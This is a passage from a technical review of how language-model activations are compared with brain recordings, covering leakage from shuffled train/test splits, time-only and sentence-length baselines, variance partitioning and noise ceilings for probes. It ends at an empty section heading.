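Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) ran that experiment in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation* to try to recover the meaning of a sentence from brain activity. They trained their decoder on responses to 180 separate words and used passages of text only to test it, so they did not have to divide the passages between training and test.

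They ran two experiments with passages. The larger one used 96 four-sentence passages, four on each of 24 topics. The musical instruments topic, for example, has one passage each on the clarinet, accordion, piano and violin. The smaller one used 72 passages of three or four sentences, 243 sentences in all, on 24 other topics. Each sentence stayed on screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap, with another four seconds between passages. Participants read everything three times, and the dataset contains the average of the three responses.

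Researchers who later used the data to evaluate language models had to train and test on the same passages. When Schrimpf and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, they randomly assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets. If 48 of the 384 sentences are held out this way, 99.8% of test sentences have at least one other sentence from the same passage in the training set.

Responses to sentences in the same passage are alike partly because the sentences share a topic and partly because they are read close together in time, so anything that changes slowly, such as the reader's alertness, affects them all. GPT2-XL's activations are also similar within a passage, since the researchers feed in the earlier sentences as context. If a voxel happened to be unusually active while someone read about the clarinet, the regression can learn from three of the sentences that clarinet-like activations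 go with a high response, and then predict the fourth correctly. This would raise its score even if the voxel's activity had nothing to do with clarinets or reading.

The alternative is a contiguous split, which keeps each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set.

### Features that encode only time

Feghhi and colleagues measured the effect with the Orthogonal Autocorrelated Sequences Model (OASM), a set of features that contain no language. They started with an identity matrix with one row and one column per sentence, then smoothed each 1 into the columns of neighbouring sentences within the same passage. As a result, sentences in the same passage have similar features, while sentences in different passages have orthogonal ones.

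A miniature version with two passages of two sentences might look like this:

| Sentence | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage A, first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage A, second | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage B, first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Passage B, second | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose the first sentence of passage A is in the training set, with a response 3 units above average, and the second is in the test set. The smallest weights that reproduce the training response are 2.4 for column 1 and 1.2 for column 2. For the second sentence they predict 0.5 × 2.4 + 1 × 1.2 = 2.4, so the model has copied most of the neighbour's response. If both sentences are in the test set, the training data contain no information about columns 1 and 2, so their weights stay at zero and the model predicts the average response. OASM therefore can't score above zero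 on a contiguous split.

With shuffled splits, OASM outscored GPT2-XL in both of the passage experiments. To find out how far the two explained the same variance, Feghhi and colleagues also fitted a regression with both sets of features and calculated

share accounted for = 1 − (R² of both together − R² of OASM) / R² of GPT2-XL

If GPT2-XL scored 0.10, OASM 0.12 and the two together 0.14, GPT2-XL would add only 0.02 to OASM's score. OASM would then account for the other 0.08, or 80%, of what GPT2-XL explains. The actual percentages were 81.5% in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one.

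Some of the 81.5% of GPT2-XL's score that OASM explains probably reflects language, because sentences in the same passage share a topic as well as a time. A shuffled split cannot separate the effects of topic and time, so the score is poor evidence for either.

A permutation test that shuffles individual sentences would not reveal the problem, because it would destroy the autocorrelation in the shuffled data and make OASM look highly significant. Shuffling responses between whole passages and refitting would reveal it. OASM treats all passages alike, so in the experiment where every passage has four sentences, its score would hardly change after the shuffle, and its p-value would be far from significant.

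The choice of split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL looked most like the brain. The middle layers scored best with contiguous splits but worst with shuffled ones, which favored the early and late layers. A researcher who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore have picked from the wrong part of the network. Across the 48 layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller one.

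### Three datasets and 45 models

In April 2026, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues published a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, in *Nature Communications*, covering the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not score significantly higher than OASM on any dataset, with or without a ridge penalty in the regression and regardless of how the researchers combined each sentence's token activations. With contiguous splits, OASM scored zero, and GPT2-XL scored lower than with shuffled splits but significantly higher than OASM.

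| Dataset | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that OASM accounts for, shuffled splits | Correlation of layer scores between shuffled and contiguous splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, fMRI | Over 80% | −0.86 to −0.60 |
| Sentences, electrodes on the brain | Over 50% | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Stories, fMRI | Nearly 100% | −0.65 to 0.46 |

The ranges come from three ways of combining tokens. The figure for stories is the least reliable, because the calculation divides by the amount GPT2-XL explains, which is almost nothing for stories. The electrode data were affected least, probably because electrical recordings have less autocorrelation than fMRI.

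Hadidi and colleagues then tested 45 models to see which of Schrimpf and colleagues' conclusions still held. The most influential conclusion was that models that are better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. With contiguous splits and the best way of combining tokens for each model, this correlation was significant only if the comparison included static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. Among models that use context, it was not significant in any dataset. Models that process text only from left to right, such as GPT2-XL, also no longer had a consistent advantage over models that process it in both directions.

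One argument for shuffled splits is that they expose the regression to a wider range of meanings, since no passage is missing entirely from the training set. Hadidi and colleagues answer that the passage dataset has several passages per topic, so a researcher can hold out the passage about the clarinet and still train on those about the accordion, piano and violin.

They found eight studies that used shuffled splits, only one of which clearly said so. Seven of the eight used the datasets from Schrimpf and colleagues. Among 28 language studies on other datasets, they found just one with shuffled splits, and they stress that many studies in the field avoid these errors. They limit their conclusion about next-word prediction to the three datasets, because studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict text better have higher brain scores.

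Even with contiguous splits, a sentence's length and position can help predict responses to passages the regression has never seen, so some uninteresting explanations remain.

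## Low-level features as rival explanations of brain scores

GPT2-XL may predict a voxel's response only because its activations encode a feature as simple as sentence length. To test this, researchers have to measure how much the activations improve a prediction based on length alone.

### Dividing up the explained variance

Comparing two models' scores doesn't show whether they explain the same part of a brain response. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, point out that when one model predicts a voxel slightly better than another, the weaker model may explain part of what the stronger one explains, or something different.

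Variance partitioning separates these cases. Researchers fit one regression on the nuisance features, one on the language model's activations and one on both together, and then subtract:

unique variance of the activations = R²(both) − R²(nuisance)

unique variance of the nuisance features = R²(both) − R²(activations)

shared variance = R²(nuisance) + R²(activations) − R²(both)

Feghhi and colleagues predicted brain responses from the larger of Pereira and colleagues' two passage experiments, holding out whole passages. The average R² was 0.0147 with sentence length and position, 0.0315 with GPT2-XL and 0.0340 with both. GPT2-XL therefore explains 0.0193 beyond length and position, which add only 0.0025 to GPT2-XL's score. The remaining 0.0122, or 39% of GPT2-XL's score, could come from either.

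The method also works with more than two sets of features. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021) fitted one regression with five feature sets, then five more that each left out one set. The drop in explained variance when a set is left out is that set's unique variance.

However, a feature can explain unique variance in a voxel that doesn't respond to it. Suppose a voxel follows only a sentence's meaning, and one activation is the sum of meaning and position, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The activation alone explains half of the voxel's variance, and position alone explains none. A regression with both can subtract position from the activation and recover meaning exactly, so R² is 1. Position's unique variance is therefore 0.5, and the shared variance is −0.5. Statisticians call this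 suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025), a study of vision, warns that suppression can inflate estimates of unique variance.

Overfitting causes the opposite error, because extra features can lower the score on held-out data and make the unique variance too small or even negative. Feghhi and colleagues therefore kept the best-scoring combination of features for each voxel, and the figures above for length and position and for the joint regression include this correction. A small unique variance may also be due to chance. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) tests this by shuffling blocks of the data 1,000 times and repeating the whole partition each time.

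### A separate penalty for each set of features

Ordinary ridge regression is biased against small sets of features. Sentence length is one column of numbers, while GPT2-XL has 1,600 columns, which need a large penalty λ when there are only 384 sentences. Researchers usually scale every column to a variance of 1. Ridge then divides each direction's covariance with the target by that direction's variance plus λ/n. If λ/n is 9 and length is uncorrelated with the other columns, its weight shrinks to a tenth of what it would be without a penalty. But hundreds of GPT2-XL's columns may vary together, and a direction with a variance of 300 loses only 3% of its weight. Length therefore contributes little to the joint regression, even if it is a good predictor. This makes the joint score too low, along with both unique variances.

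Banded ridge regression gives each set its own penalty. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ₁ × (sum of squared nuisance weights) + λ₂ × (sum of squared activation weights)

and researchers choose λ₁ and λ₂ by cross-validation. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression*, explain that the method can also discard a set that doesn't help, because a very large penalty pushes all of its weights towards zero. The drawback is the cost of the search. The number of possible combinations of penalties grows exponentially with the number of sets, so Feghhi and colleagues tried up to 1,000 random combinations instead of all of them.

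### Why an untrained network can predict the brain

Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models, whose weights were random, predicted brain responses surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer, the network design behind GPT2-XL and most other language models, might make a network's computations more brain-like even without training. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi and colleagues describe a proposal by AlKhamissi and colleagues that takes this idea further, treating the brain's language processing as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder.

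Feghhi and colleagues tested whether sentence length and position could explain the brain scores of untrained networks. They created ten versions of GPT2-XL with random weights and fitted every combination of sentence length, sentence position and the untrained activations. In both passage experiments, length and position without the activations had the highest average score of any combination. The untrained activations significantly improved on length and position in 1.83% of voxels in the larger experiment and 1.33% in the smaller one, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the threshold they used. No voxels showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple testing. When the best combination was chosen for each voxel, length and position accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that the untrained network explained.

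A random network encodes sentence length because of a function called GELU, which GPT2-XL applies to intermediate values in every layer:

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x)

GELU multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. For example, it turns 1 into 0.84 and −1 into −0.16. Inputs that average zero therefore produce outputs that average more than zero, about 0.28 if the inputs are standard normal. The layer's random weights turn this average into a fixed vector m, which becomes part of every token's activation. When Feghhi and colleagues added up the activations of a sentence's tokens, the sum contained m once for each token, so a linear regression can recover the sentence's length from it.

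Position enters even earlier, before the first layer, when GPT2-XL adds a vector to each token that depends only on the token's place in the text. In an untrained network these vectors are random, but they are the same for every passage, so the second sentences of two passages share many of them. In the larger experiment, where position was the more useful of the two features, the best activations came from before the first layer in six of the ten random networks.

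Hadidi and colleagues later found no voxel, electrode or brain region in any of their three datasets where the untrained network significantly improved on predictions from position and word rate. So the scores of untrained networks on these datasets are not evidence that the transformer design is brain-like.

### How much a trained model adds

Length and position explain much less of a trained model's score. Feghhi and colleagues added more complex features one set at a time and calculated how much of trained GPT2-XL's explained variance they accounted for:

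| Features in the regression | Larger experiment | Smaller experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Also static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Also word senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Also sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The word-sense features distinguish, for example, a computer mouse from the animal. For sentence structure, Feghhi and colleagues averaged GPT2-XL's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different content words, so the last row depends on the model it is meant to explain. The static embeddings also came from a language model, but replacing them with GloVe, a simpler set of word vectors, gave similar results (82.3% and 87.0%).

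Hadidi and colleagues (2026) combined position with word rate, the number of words in a sentence or in a two-second stretch of speech. For the passages, they also added GloVe. These features accounted for over 85% of GPT2-XL's explained variance for the passages, over 80% for the sentences in the electrode data and nearly 100% for the stories. Adding GPT2-XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the 60 brain regions in the story data. The results were similar for three other language models.

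GPT2-XL may still explain some brain activity that simpler features do not. On the passages, it scored significantly higher than position, word rate and GloVe together for two of the three ways of combining a sentence's tokens. The datasets are also small, and overfitting lowers the score of a model with 1,600 features more than that of a handful of simple features.

GloVe differs from nuisance baselines such as sentence length, because a voxel that word vectors predict may well respond to what the words mean, just not to their context. But in the passage data, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained, so the passages are poorly suited even to showing that a voxel responds to the meanings of single words.

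### Deleting a property from the activations

Researchers can remove a nuisance feature from the activations instead of adding it to the regression. In *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2023) predicted each activation from a property such as sentence length, using ridge regression. They subtracted the predictions, trained a new encoding model on the residuals and measured how far the brain score fell.

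With unlimited data and no ridge penalty, removal and variance partitioning give the same answer. What is left of the activations is uncorrelated with the property, so

R²(both) = R²(property) + R²(remaining activations)

The score of the remaining activations is therefore their unique variance, and the drop in score is the shared variance. In the GPT2-XL example, removing length and position would ideally reduce the R² from 0.0315 to 0.0193. In practice the two methods can give somewhat different results, because researchers use penalties and limited data. With removal, researchers also have the advantage that they can use a probe to check whether it worked.

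Oota, Gupta and Toneva applied the method to BERT and to fMRI recordings of 18 people listening to a story. They removed six properties: sentence length, two measures of syntax, the tense of the main verb, and whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. Probes could no longer recover the properties well. In BERT's sixth layer, for example, a probe's accuracy at telling present from past tense fell from 87% to 44%.

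Removing any one of the six properties significantly lowered the brain score, but removing random labels did not, so the drops were not a side effect of the removal procedure. A substantial part of the score remained even with all six removed, so sentence length alone did not explain BERT's match with the brain, at least for this story.

### Word length and the auditory cortex

A low-level feature sometimes explains nearly all of a model's ability to predict brain activity. Language models trained only on writing can predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, attributes this to word length. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, so a model that encodes the letters can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which tracks the sounds. When her group located and disrupted a model's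 representation of word length, the model could no longer predict that activity.

She adds that the group caught the problem only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood. If a text model had predicted activity in a less familiar region for the same reason, researchers might have taken the result as a discovery about that region.

In *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik, Toneva and colleagues (2023) compared sensory and language regions in six people who had read and listened to the same stories. The researchers removed information about the number of letters, the number of words and the variation in word length from three text models. During listening, this eliminated almost all of the models' match with the early auditory cortex but left most of their match with language regions. Removing the number of letters alone from BERT lowered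 its score during reading by 80 to 100% in the early visual cortex and by 0 to 20% in language regions.

Wav2Vec2.0 and Whisper, two models trained on speech, also scored high in language regions, but those scores fell to chance after the removal of low-level features. A high raw score in a language region thus had different explanations in the two kinds of model. The result is also good evidence that removal can tell these explanations apart and doesn't simply eliminate every score.

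### Evidence for more than word-level information

Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, tried to isolate what a model gains from combining words. They used three versions of GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They scrambled the words within each 20-word stretch of text they gave the model. Each stretch still contains the same words, so they reason that a lower brain score can't come from losing information about single words.

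It could be due to worse next-word prediction, however, so they trained a copy of each model further on other parts of the chapter. They stopped at a point where scrambling harmed the copy's next-word prediction about as much as the original's. Then they compared how much scrambling lowered the two models' brain scores:

(tuned − tuned with scrambling) − (original − original with scrambling)

If brain scores rise linearly with next-word prediction, the effect of prediction cancels out. The remainder was positive in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, in all three versions of GPT-2. Merlin and Toneva suggest that this remainder reflects information that spans several words, such as syntax.

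The design is clever, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The eight readers differed so much that statistical significance was hard to reach, and the effect shrank as the models got larger. The straight line relating next-word prediction to brain scores is also only an approximation, since the two correlated at 0.61.

Researchers can also test whether a network trained on something other than language does equally well. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used the smaller of the two passage experiments to test three transformers trained on protein sequences. The protein models' brain scores were at most 0.03 of the noise ceiling, compared with 0.23 for the weakest model trained on text.

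So training on language makes a large difference, but length and position could still explain some of the results. For the protein models, Parra used the activation of a single marker token, which avoids the effect of length that builds up when researchers sum over all the tokens. In the same experiment, Feghhi and colleagues got an R² of 0.0314 from length and position alone, close to GPT2-XL's 0.0371. Parra reports no such baseline and doesn't say whether sentences from one passage stayed on the same side of the split.

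Parra also found that deleting the models' position information lowered brain scores by up to 0.4 and concluded that the match depends on the structure of sentences. But the scores would also have fallen if they depended on where each sentence came in its passage.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing five models trained on simple stories with 20 trained on computer code. It keeps text from the same context together when splitting all but one of its datasets. It attributes the match with the brain to training on natural language.

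*Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) tests word rate most directly. Word rate strongly predicted activity in the auditory cortex and moderately predicted activity in the language network. The researchers also regressed word rate out of surprisal, −log P(word given its context), which is high when a word is unexpected. What remained of surprisal still predicted activity in the language network better than in the auditory cortex. The language network therefore seems to respond to how predictable words are as well as how fast they arrive.

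### When the control removes too much

A nuisance feature may correlate with what researchers want to study, or even be part of it. In the electrode recordings, activity at many sites rises from word to word within a sentence, and the team that recorded the data linked this rise to the construction of meaning. A word's position also predicts the rise very well. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that the variance they assign to position may reflect position itself, linguistic content that changes with position, or both.

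Token count is just as ambiguous. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) finds that features tracking token count are among the most useful for predicting responses in language regions, even when surprisal is also in the regression. It links these features to how difficult a text is to process, partly because token count also reflects how rare the words are. Treating token count as a nuisance variable could therefore remove the brain's response to difficulty.

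Removal has the same problem. When Oota, Çelik and colleagues removed pairs of adjacent speech sounds from BERT, its score fell by 20 to 40% even in language regions. They suspect this is because such pairs help identify short words. If so, removing a feature that was supposed to describe only sound also removed information about which words people heard. Oota, Gupta and Toneva likewise warn that their method removes anything correlated with the chosen property.

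These errors can be large. Suppose a voxel responds only to meaning, and meaning has a correlation of 0.8 with position. Suppose also that a language model's activation is an equal mixture of meaning and unrelated noise. Position then explains 64% of the voxel's variance, the activation explains 50%, and the two together explain 73.5%. The activation's unique variance is only 9.5%, so position appears to account for 81% of the model's score. Hadidi and colleagues would see a similar percentage if the voxel did respond to position.

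When features overlap this much, reporting a range is safer. In the larger passage experiment, leaving suppression aside, GPT2-XL's own contribution is at least 0.0193, if all the shared variance belongs to length and position, and at most 0.0315, if none of it does. With more data, researchers could estimate these limits more precisely, but the range wouldn't narrow. To narrow it, they need texts in which length and position vary independently of content, for example by placing the same sentence early in one passage and late in another.

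## What could serve as a ceiling for a probe

A language model with fixed weights computes essentially the same activations every time it reads the same text. Rounding errors can differ slightly from run to run, but they have little effect. In *SCRIBE*, Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) had four language models rate the same words in two runs, and the correlation between the models' ratings and people's changed by at most 0.002.

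The network itself has no noise, so applying the formula for brain recordings to its activations would give a noise variance of zero and a ceiling of 1. But a probe predicts labels, and the people who supply them make mistakes and disagree with one another, so the probe's score can still have a ceiling below 1.

Researchers could estimate a probe's ceiling from the reliability of the labels, from how much information the text contains about the label, or from paraphrases of a sentence, treated as repeated trials. Label reliability is the closest equivalent of the noise ceiling for brain recordings.

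### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose a test set has 500 sentences labelled true or false, and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A probe that classifies every sentence correctly has an expected accuracy of 0.90, because it disagrees with the wrong labels. The number of wrong labels varies by chance, which gives the accuracy a standard error of about 0.013, so the same probe could easily score 0.92.

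For a probe that is right about the truth with probability a, when a share ε of the labels is wrong at random,

expected accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

The second term covers sentences on which the probe and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. A probe with a true accuracy of 0.90 would score 0.82 on these labels. Dividing 0.82 by the ceiling gives 0.91, which is slightly too high, and the error grows as the probe gets worse. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.50 with or without wrong labels, but dividing by 0.90 gives 0.56. It is better to solve the equation for a, which gives (score − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

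Nobody knows ε in advance, but researchers can estimate it by having two people label the same sentences. If each makes independent mistakes on 10% of them, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. An agreement rate A therefore implies

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

If three such people label every sentence and the researcher uses the majority label, only 2.8% of the labels will be wrong, and the ceiling rises to 0.97.

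A model can exceed the agreement rate, so the rate is not itself a ceiling, although researchers sometimes call it one. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) used language models to sort people's descriptions of words into four categories. It lists the agreement between two human coders, 64.25%, as the human ceiling, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human labels 69.3% of the time. This can happen when a model makes fewer mistakes than a coder, because both coders' mistakes lower their agreement with each other.

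A probe can also exceed a correctly calculated ceiling if the annotators share mistakes. Suppose they all mislabel the same 5% of sentences because of a popular misconception, and each also mislabels another 5% at random. A probe that recovers the truth scores 0.90, but one that has learned the misconception scores 0.95. A probe could easily learn it, since language models learn from text by people who share it. Measuring agreement wouldn't expose the problem, because the annotators agree on their shared mistakes and the formula above would also put the ceiling at 0.95. Label reliability limits how well a probe can predict what annotators agree on, which may not be the truth.

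### The reliability of an average rating

Many concepts come in degrees, such as how pleasant a word is, and researchers often average several people's ratings. The usual measure of reliability is then the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, each rating is the item's own value plus an independent error. If values have variance σᵥ² across items and errors have variance σᵣ²,

ICC(1,1) = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σᵣ²)

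ICC(1,k) = σᵥ² / (σᵥ² + σᵣ²/k)

ICC(1,1) is the reliability of one person's rating, and ICC(1,k) is the reliability of the average of k people's ratings. The model is the same as for repeated brain recordings, with raters in place of trials. If the true values have a variance of 2 and the errors in single ratings have a variance of 3, one rating has a reliability of 2/5 = 0.4. The average of eight ratings has a reliability of 2/(2 + 3/8) = 0.84, and no probe can be expected to correlate with that average at more than √0.84 = 0.92.

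Researchers can calculate the reliability without the individual ratings. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which compares language models' and people's emotional ratings of images, had only the average, the standard deviation and the number of raters for each image in one dataset. Dividing the squared standard deviation by the number of raters gives the error variance of each average. Subtracting the mean error variance from the variance of the averages leaves the variance of the values. In the example, the averages have a variance of 2.375, of which 0.375 is error, so the reliability is again 2/2.375 = 0.84.

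If a rater tends to give high numbers, this ICC counts that tendency as error. That is correct if different people rate different items. But if the same eight people rate every item, the tendency raises all the averages equally and doesn't affect their correlation with a probe, so the estimated ceiling is too low.

Matching one human rater is a much easier test than reaching the ceiling. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, used recordings of English learners whose fluency about 80 people had rated. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.39 on average, and one rater correlated with the average of all the raters at 0.62. That average had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. Uehara's scoring system scored 0.818, so it beat a typical rater but reached only about 83% of the ceiling. *How Humans and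 LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports both limits and calls the single-rater limit human-level performance.

### Two studies that use human ceilings

Kolling and colleagues wanted to describe the meaning of any word in context with 65 interpretable scores, such as how strongly the word suggests movement or pain. They asked four language models for the scores and averaged the answers. To check these averages, they had 921 people rate 323 word-property pairs on a scale from 0 to 6. People saw the word alone or in a sentence meant to weaken or strengthen the property. For "bus" and movement, the sentences were "The bus was parked at the station" and "The bus sped down the highway".

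| Condition | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of eight | Ceiling | Models' correlation | Share of ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word alone | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 80% |
| Weakening sentence | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 81% |
| Strengthening sentence | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 75% |

The models' raw correlation was lowest for strengthening sentences, partly because people agreed least about them. The models' normalised correlations imply that they explain only about 56 to 66% of the explainable variance. Kolling and colleagues estimate that averaging the judgements of 2.6 to 5.1 people would match the human consensus as well as the models do.

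They also compared their ratings with an older set of ratings of the same words, made by other people without context. The older ratings reached 84% of the ceiling, barely more than the models did. Some of the shortfall is noise in the older ratings, but two groups of people may also differ in ways that a ceiling from one group doesn't account for. A model that reaches 84% of the ceiling may therefore match the ratings as closely as another group of people would.

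Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 language models to list properties of abstract words such as "justice" and sorted the properties into categories such as emotion and social life. They then correlated each category's share of a word's properties in the models' answers with its share in people's answers. The best model reached an average correlation of 0.37, against a human ceiling of 0.97, and unreliable human data can't account for such a large gap.

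In a second test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. The main text gives the ceiling as about 0.89, which puts that model at 85% of the ceiling. An appendix gives 0.78, which would put it at 97%, and describes the strongest models as essentially at the human ceiling. The appendix defines its ceiling as the correlation between two independent groups of raters, which is a reliability. A noise-free model would correlate with one group's average at the square root of that, or 0.88, so the main text is probably right and the appendix probably omits the square root.

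Neither study trained a probe on these human ratings. They tested what models write when asked, and a model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Chlapanis and colleagues also compared activations with the human ceiling. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, they found a feature in the language model Gemma 3 whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, and they plotted these correlations as percentages of the ceiling. But they chose the best-matching feature from many candidates using the same ratings they scored it on, which favours high scores, and the ceiling doesn't correct for that.

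No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a probe and divided its score by a ceiling based on rater reliability. The calculation is easy when the individual ratings are available, but some datasets contain only averages, which don't show how much the raters disagreed. Kolling and colleagues reported raw correlations for one such dataset.

### The information in the text

Even with reliable labels, a probe may not be able to reach an accuracy of 1, because the text may not determine the label. Suppose a fifth of sentences are ambiguous between two equally likely labels and the rest are clear. A perfect reader would correctly label all of the clear sentences and, on average, half of the ambiguous ones, for an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.90.

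Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, apply this idea to probes. They measure the mutual information between a label T and a sentence S,

I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before reading the sentence and H(T|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. The activations R are a function of the sentence. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, applying a function can lose information but never add any, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S).

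Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce the same activations. A sufficiently powerful decoder could then recover the sentence from its activations, so R has at least as much information about the label as S does, and the two amounts must therefore be equal. The assumption is mild if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than sentences and two sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same one.

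An unrestricted probe therefore has the same ceiling at every layer that preserves the input. This is the "decoding from the retina" problem that Ivanova and colleagues describe. If a probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 5, the difference must come from how easily it can extract the answer, because the text is the same at both layers. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language rather than about the activations, and they want researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

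Real probes can fall well short of this limit. In Basque, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.17 bits. A neural-network probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.36 bits, but a probe on static word vectors, which ignore context, reduced it to 0.29 bits. A perfect probe on BERT's activations would do at least as well as one on the static vectors, because the activations also identify the word. The probes had only about 73,000 words to learn from, and richer input can be harder to use when training data is limited.

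The ceiling on R² has a similar form:

1 − (average variance of the label given the text) / (total variance of the label)

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, divides probe scores by this kind of ceiling after subtracting a baseline from both. Garg trained small transformers on simulated collections of medical-style studies. The inputs included each study's result and its sampling error, but not how much the true effects varied between studies. Garg then used a probe to recover the total precision of the evidence, which depends on that hidden variation. On a new kind of data with more sampling error, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling, which Garg could calculate exactly because the data were simulated, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score therefore rose from 78% of the ceiling to 85%, so the drop in R² came from the data rather than from a worse representation in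 the network.

For ordinary text, nobody knows how likely each label is given the sentence. Researchers can estimate the ceiling by training powerful models on the input and taking the best score, but this estimate is likely to be too low, which makes the probe seem closer to the ceiling than it is. Garg re-examined four published claims about language-model probes. For the claim about a network trained on the board game Othello, the ceiling was exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. For the other three, Garg simply set it to 1.

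A ceiling of 1 is often right but unhelpful. A decoder with the right geographical knowledge can label "Paris is the capital of France" true from the text alone. The ceiling is therefore 1 for any network that preserves the sentence, including one with random weights, so we can't use it to judge whether the network distinguishes true sentences from false ones. Random mistakes in the labels lower the ceiling below 1 because no decoder can predict them from the text, and for factual sentences they may be the only thing that does.

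### Paraphrases as repeated trials

Since repeating the same sentence changes nothing, a researcher could paraphrase it instead. Suppose a probe's scores have a variance of 3 across meanings and 1 across paraphrases of the same meaning. If the label depends only on meaning, and the effects of wording on the scores are unrelated to the label, the probe's correlation with the label can't exceed √(3/4) ≈ 0.87. Averaging the scores over four paraphrases would raise the limit to √(3/3.25) ≈ 0.96.

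This ceiling is calculated the same way as one for brain recordings, but the noise is in the probe's predictions instead of in what it predicts. So it applies only to that probe, whereas a voxel's ceiling applies to every encoding model. Another probe on the same activations could have a ceiling close to 1 if it used directions that wording doesn't affect.

Dividing by this ceiling would also hide a fault that researchers want to detect. If a probe for truth changes its output when someone rewords a sentence, it is partly responding to the wording. Division would raise a raw correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 because the probe is inconsistent. Reporting consistency separately makes more sense.

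Paraphrases work better as repeated trials if the researcher reverses the regression and predicts the activations from features of the meaning. The share of activation variance that paraphrases have in common is then a ceiling on R² for any such encoding model. If paraphrases share 30% of the variance in one coordinate, no description of meaning can explain more than 30% of it.

Both uses assume that the paraphrases keep the meaning and change everything else, which is hard to achieve. Paraphrases of a sentence about Paris will probably all contain the word "Paris", so a probe that responds to that word would look consistent. Small changes can also alter the label. In the study by Kolling and colleagues, people rated the properties 3.23 on average for words alone, 2.67 in sentences that weakened the properties and 4.23 in sentences that strengthened them.

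Kolling and colleagues also reworded their instructions to the models. Most changes of phrasing or format lowered the correlation with human ratings by at most 0.015, but replacing each property's definition with its name lowered it from 0.77 to 0.60. The small drops don't prove that the individual ratings were consistent, since many ratings could shift without affecting the correlation much.

*Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) is a partial precedent from neuroscience. It measures how consistently each brain area responds to the same concept in different forms. No participant saw the same stimulus twice, so the study couldn't estimate a ceiling from repeated trials. It estimated the ceiling from differences between participants instead, and treated consistency across forms as a property of the brain area to study, not as a way to estimate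 the ceiling.

### Weak probes and poor labels

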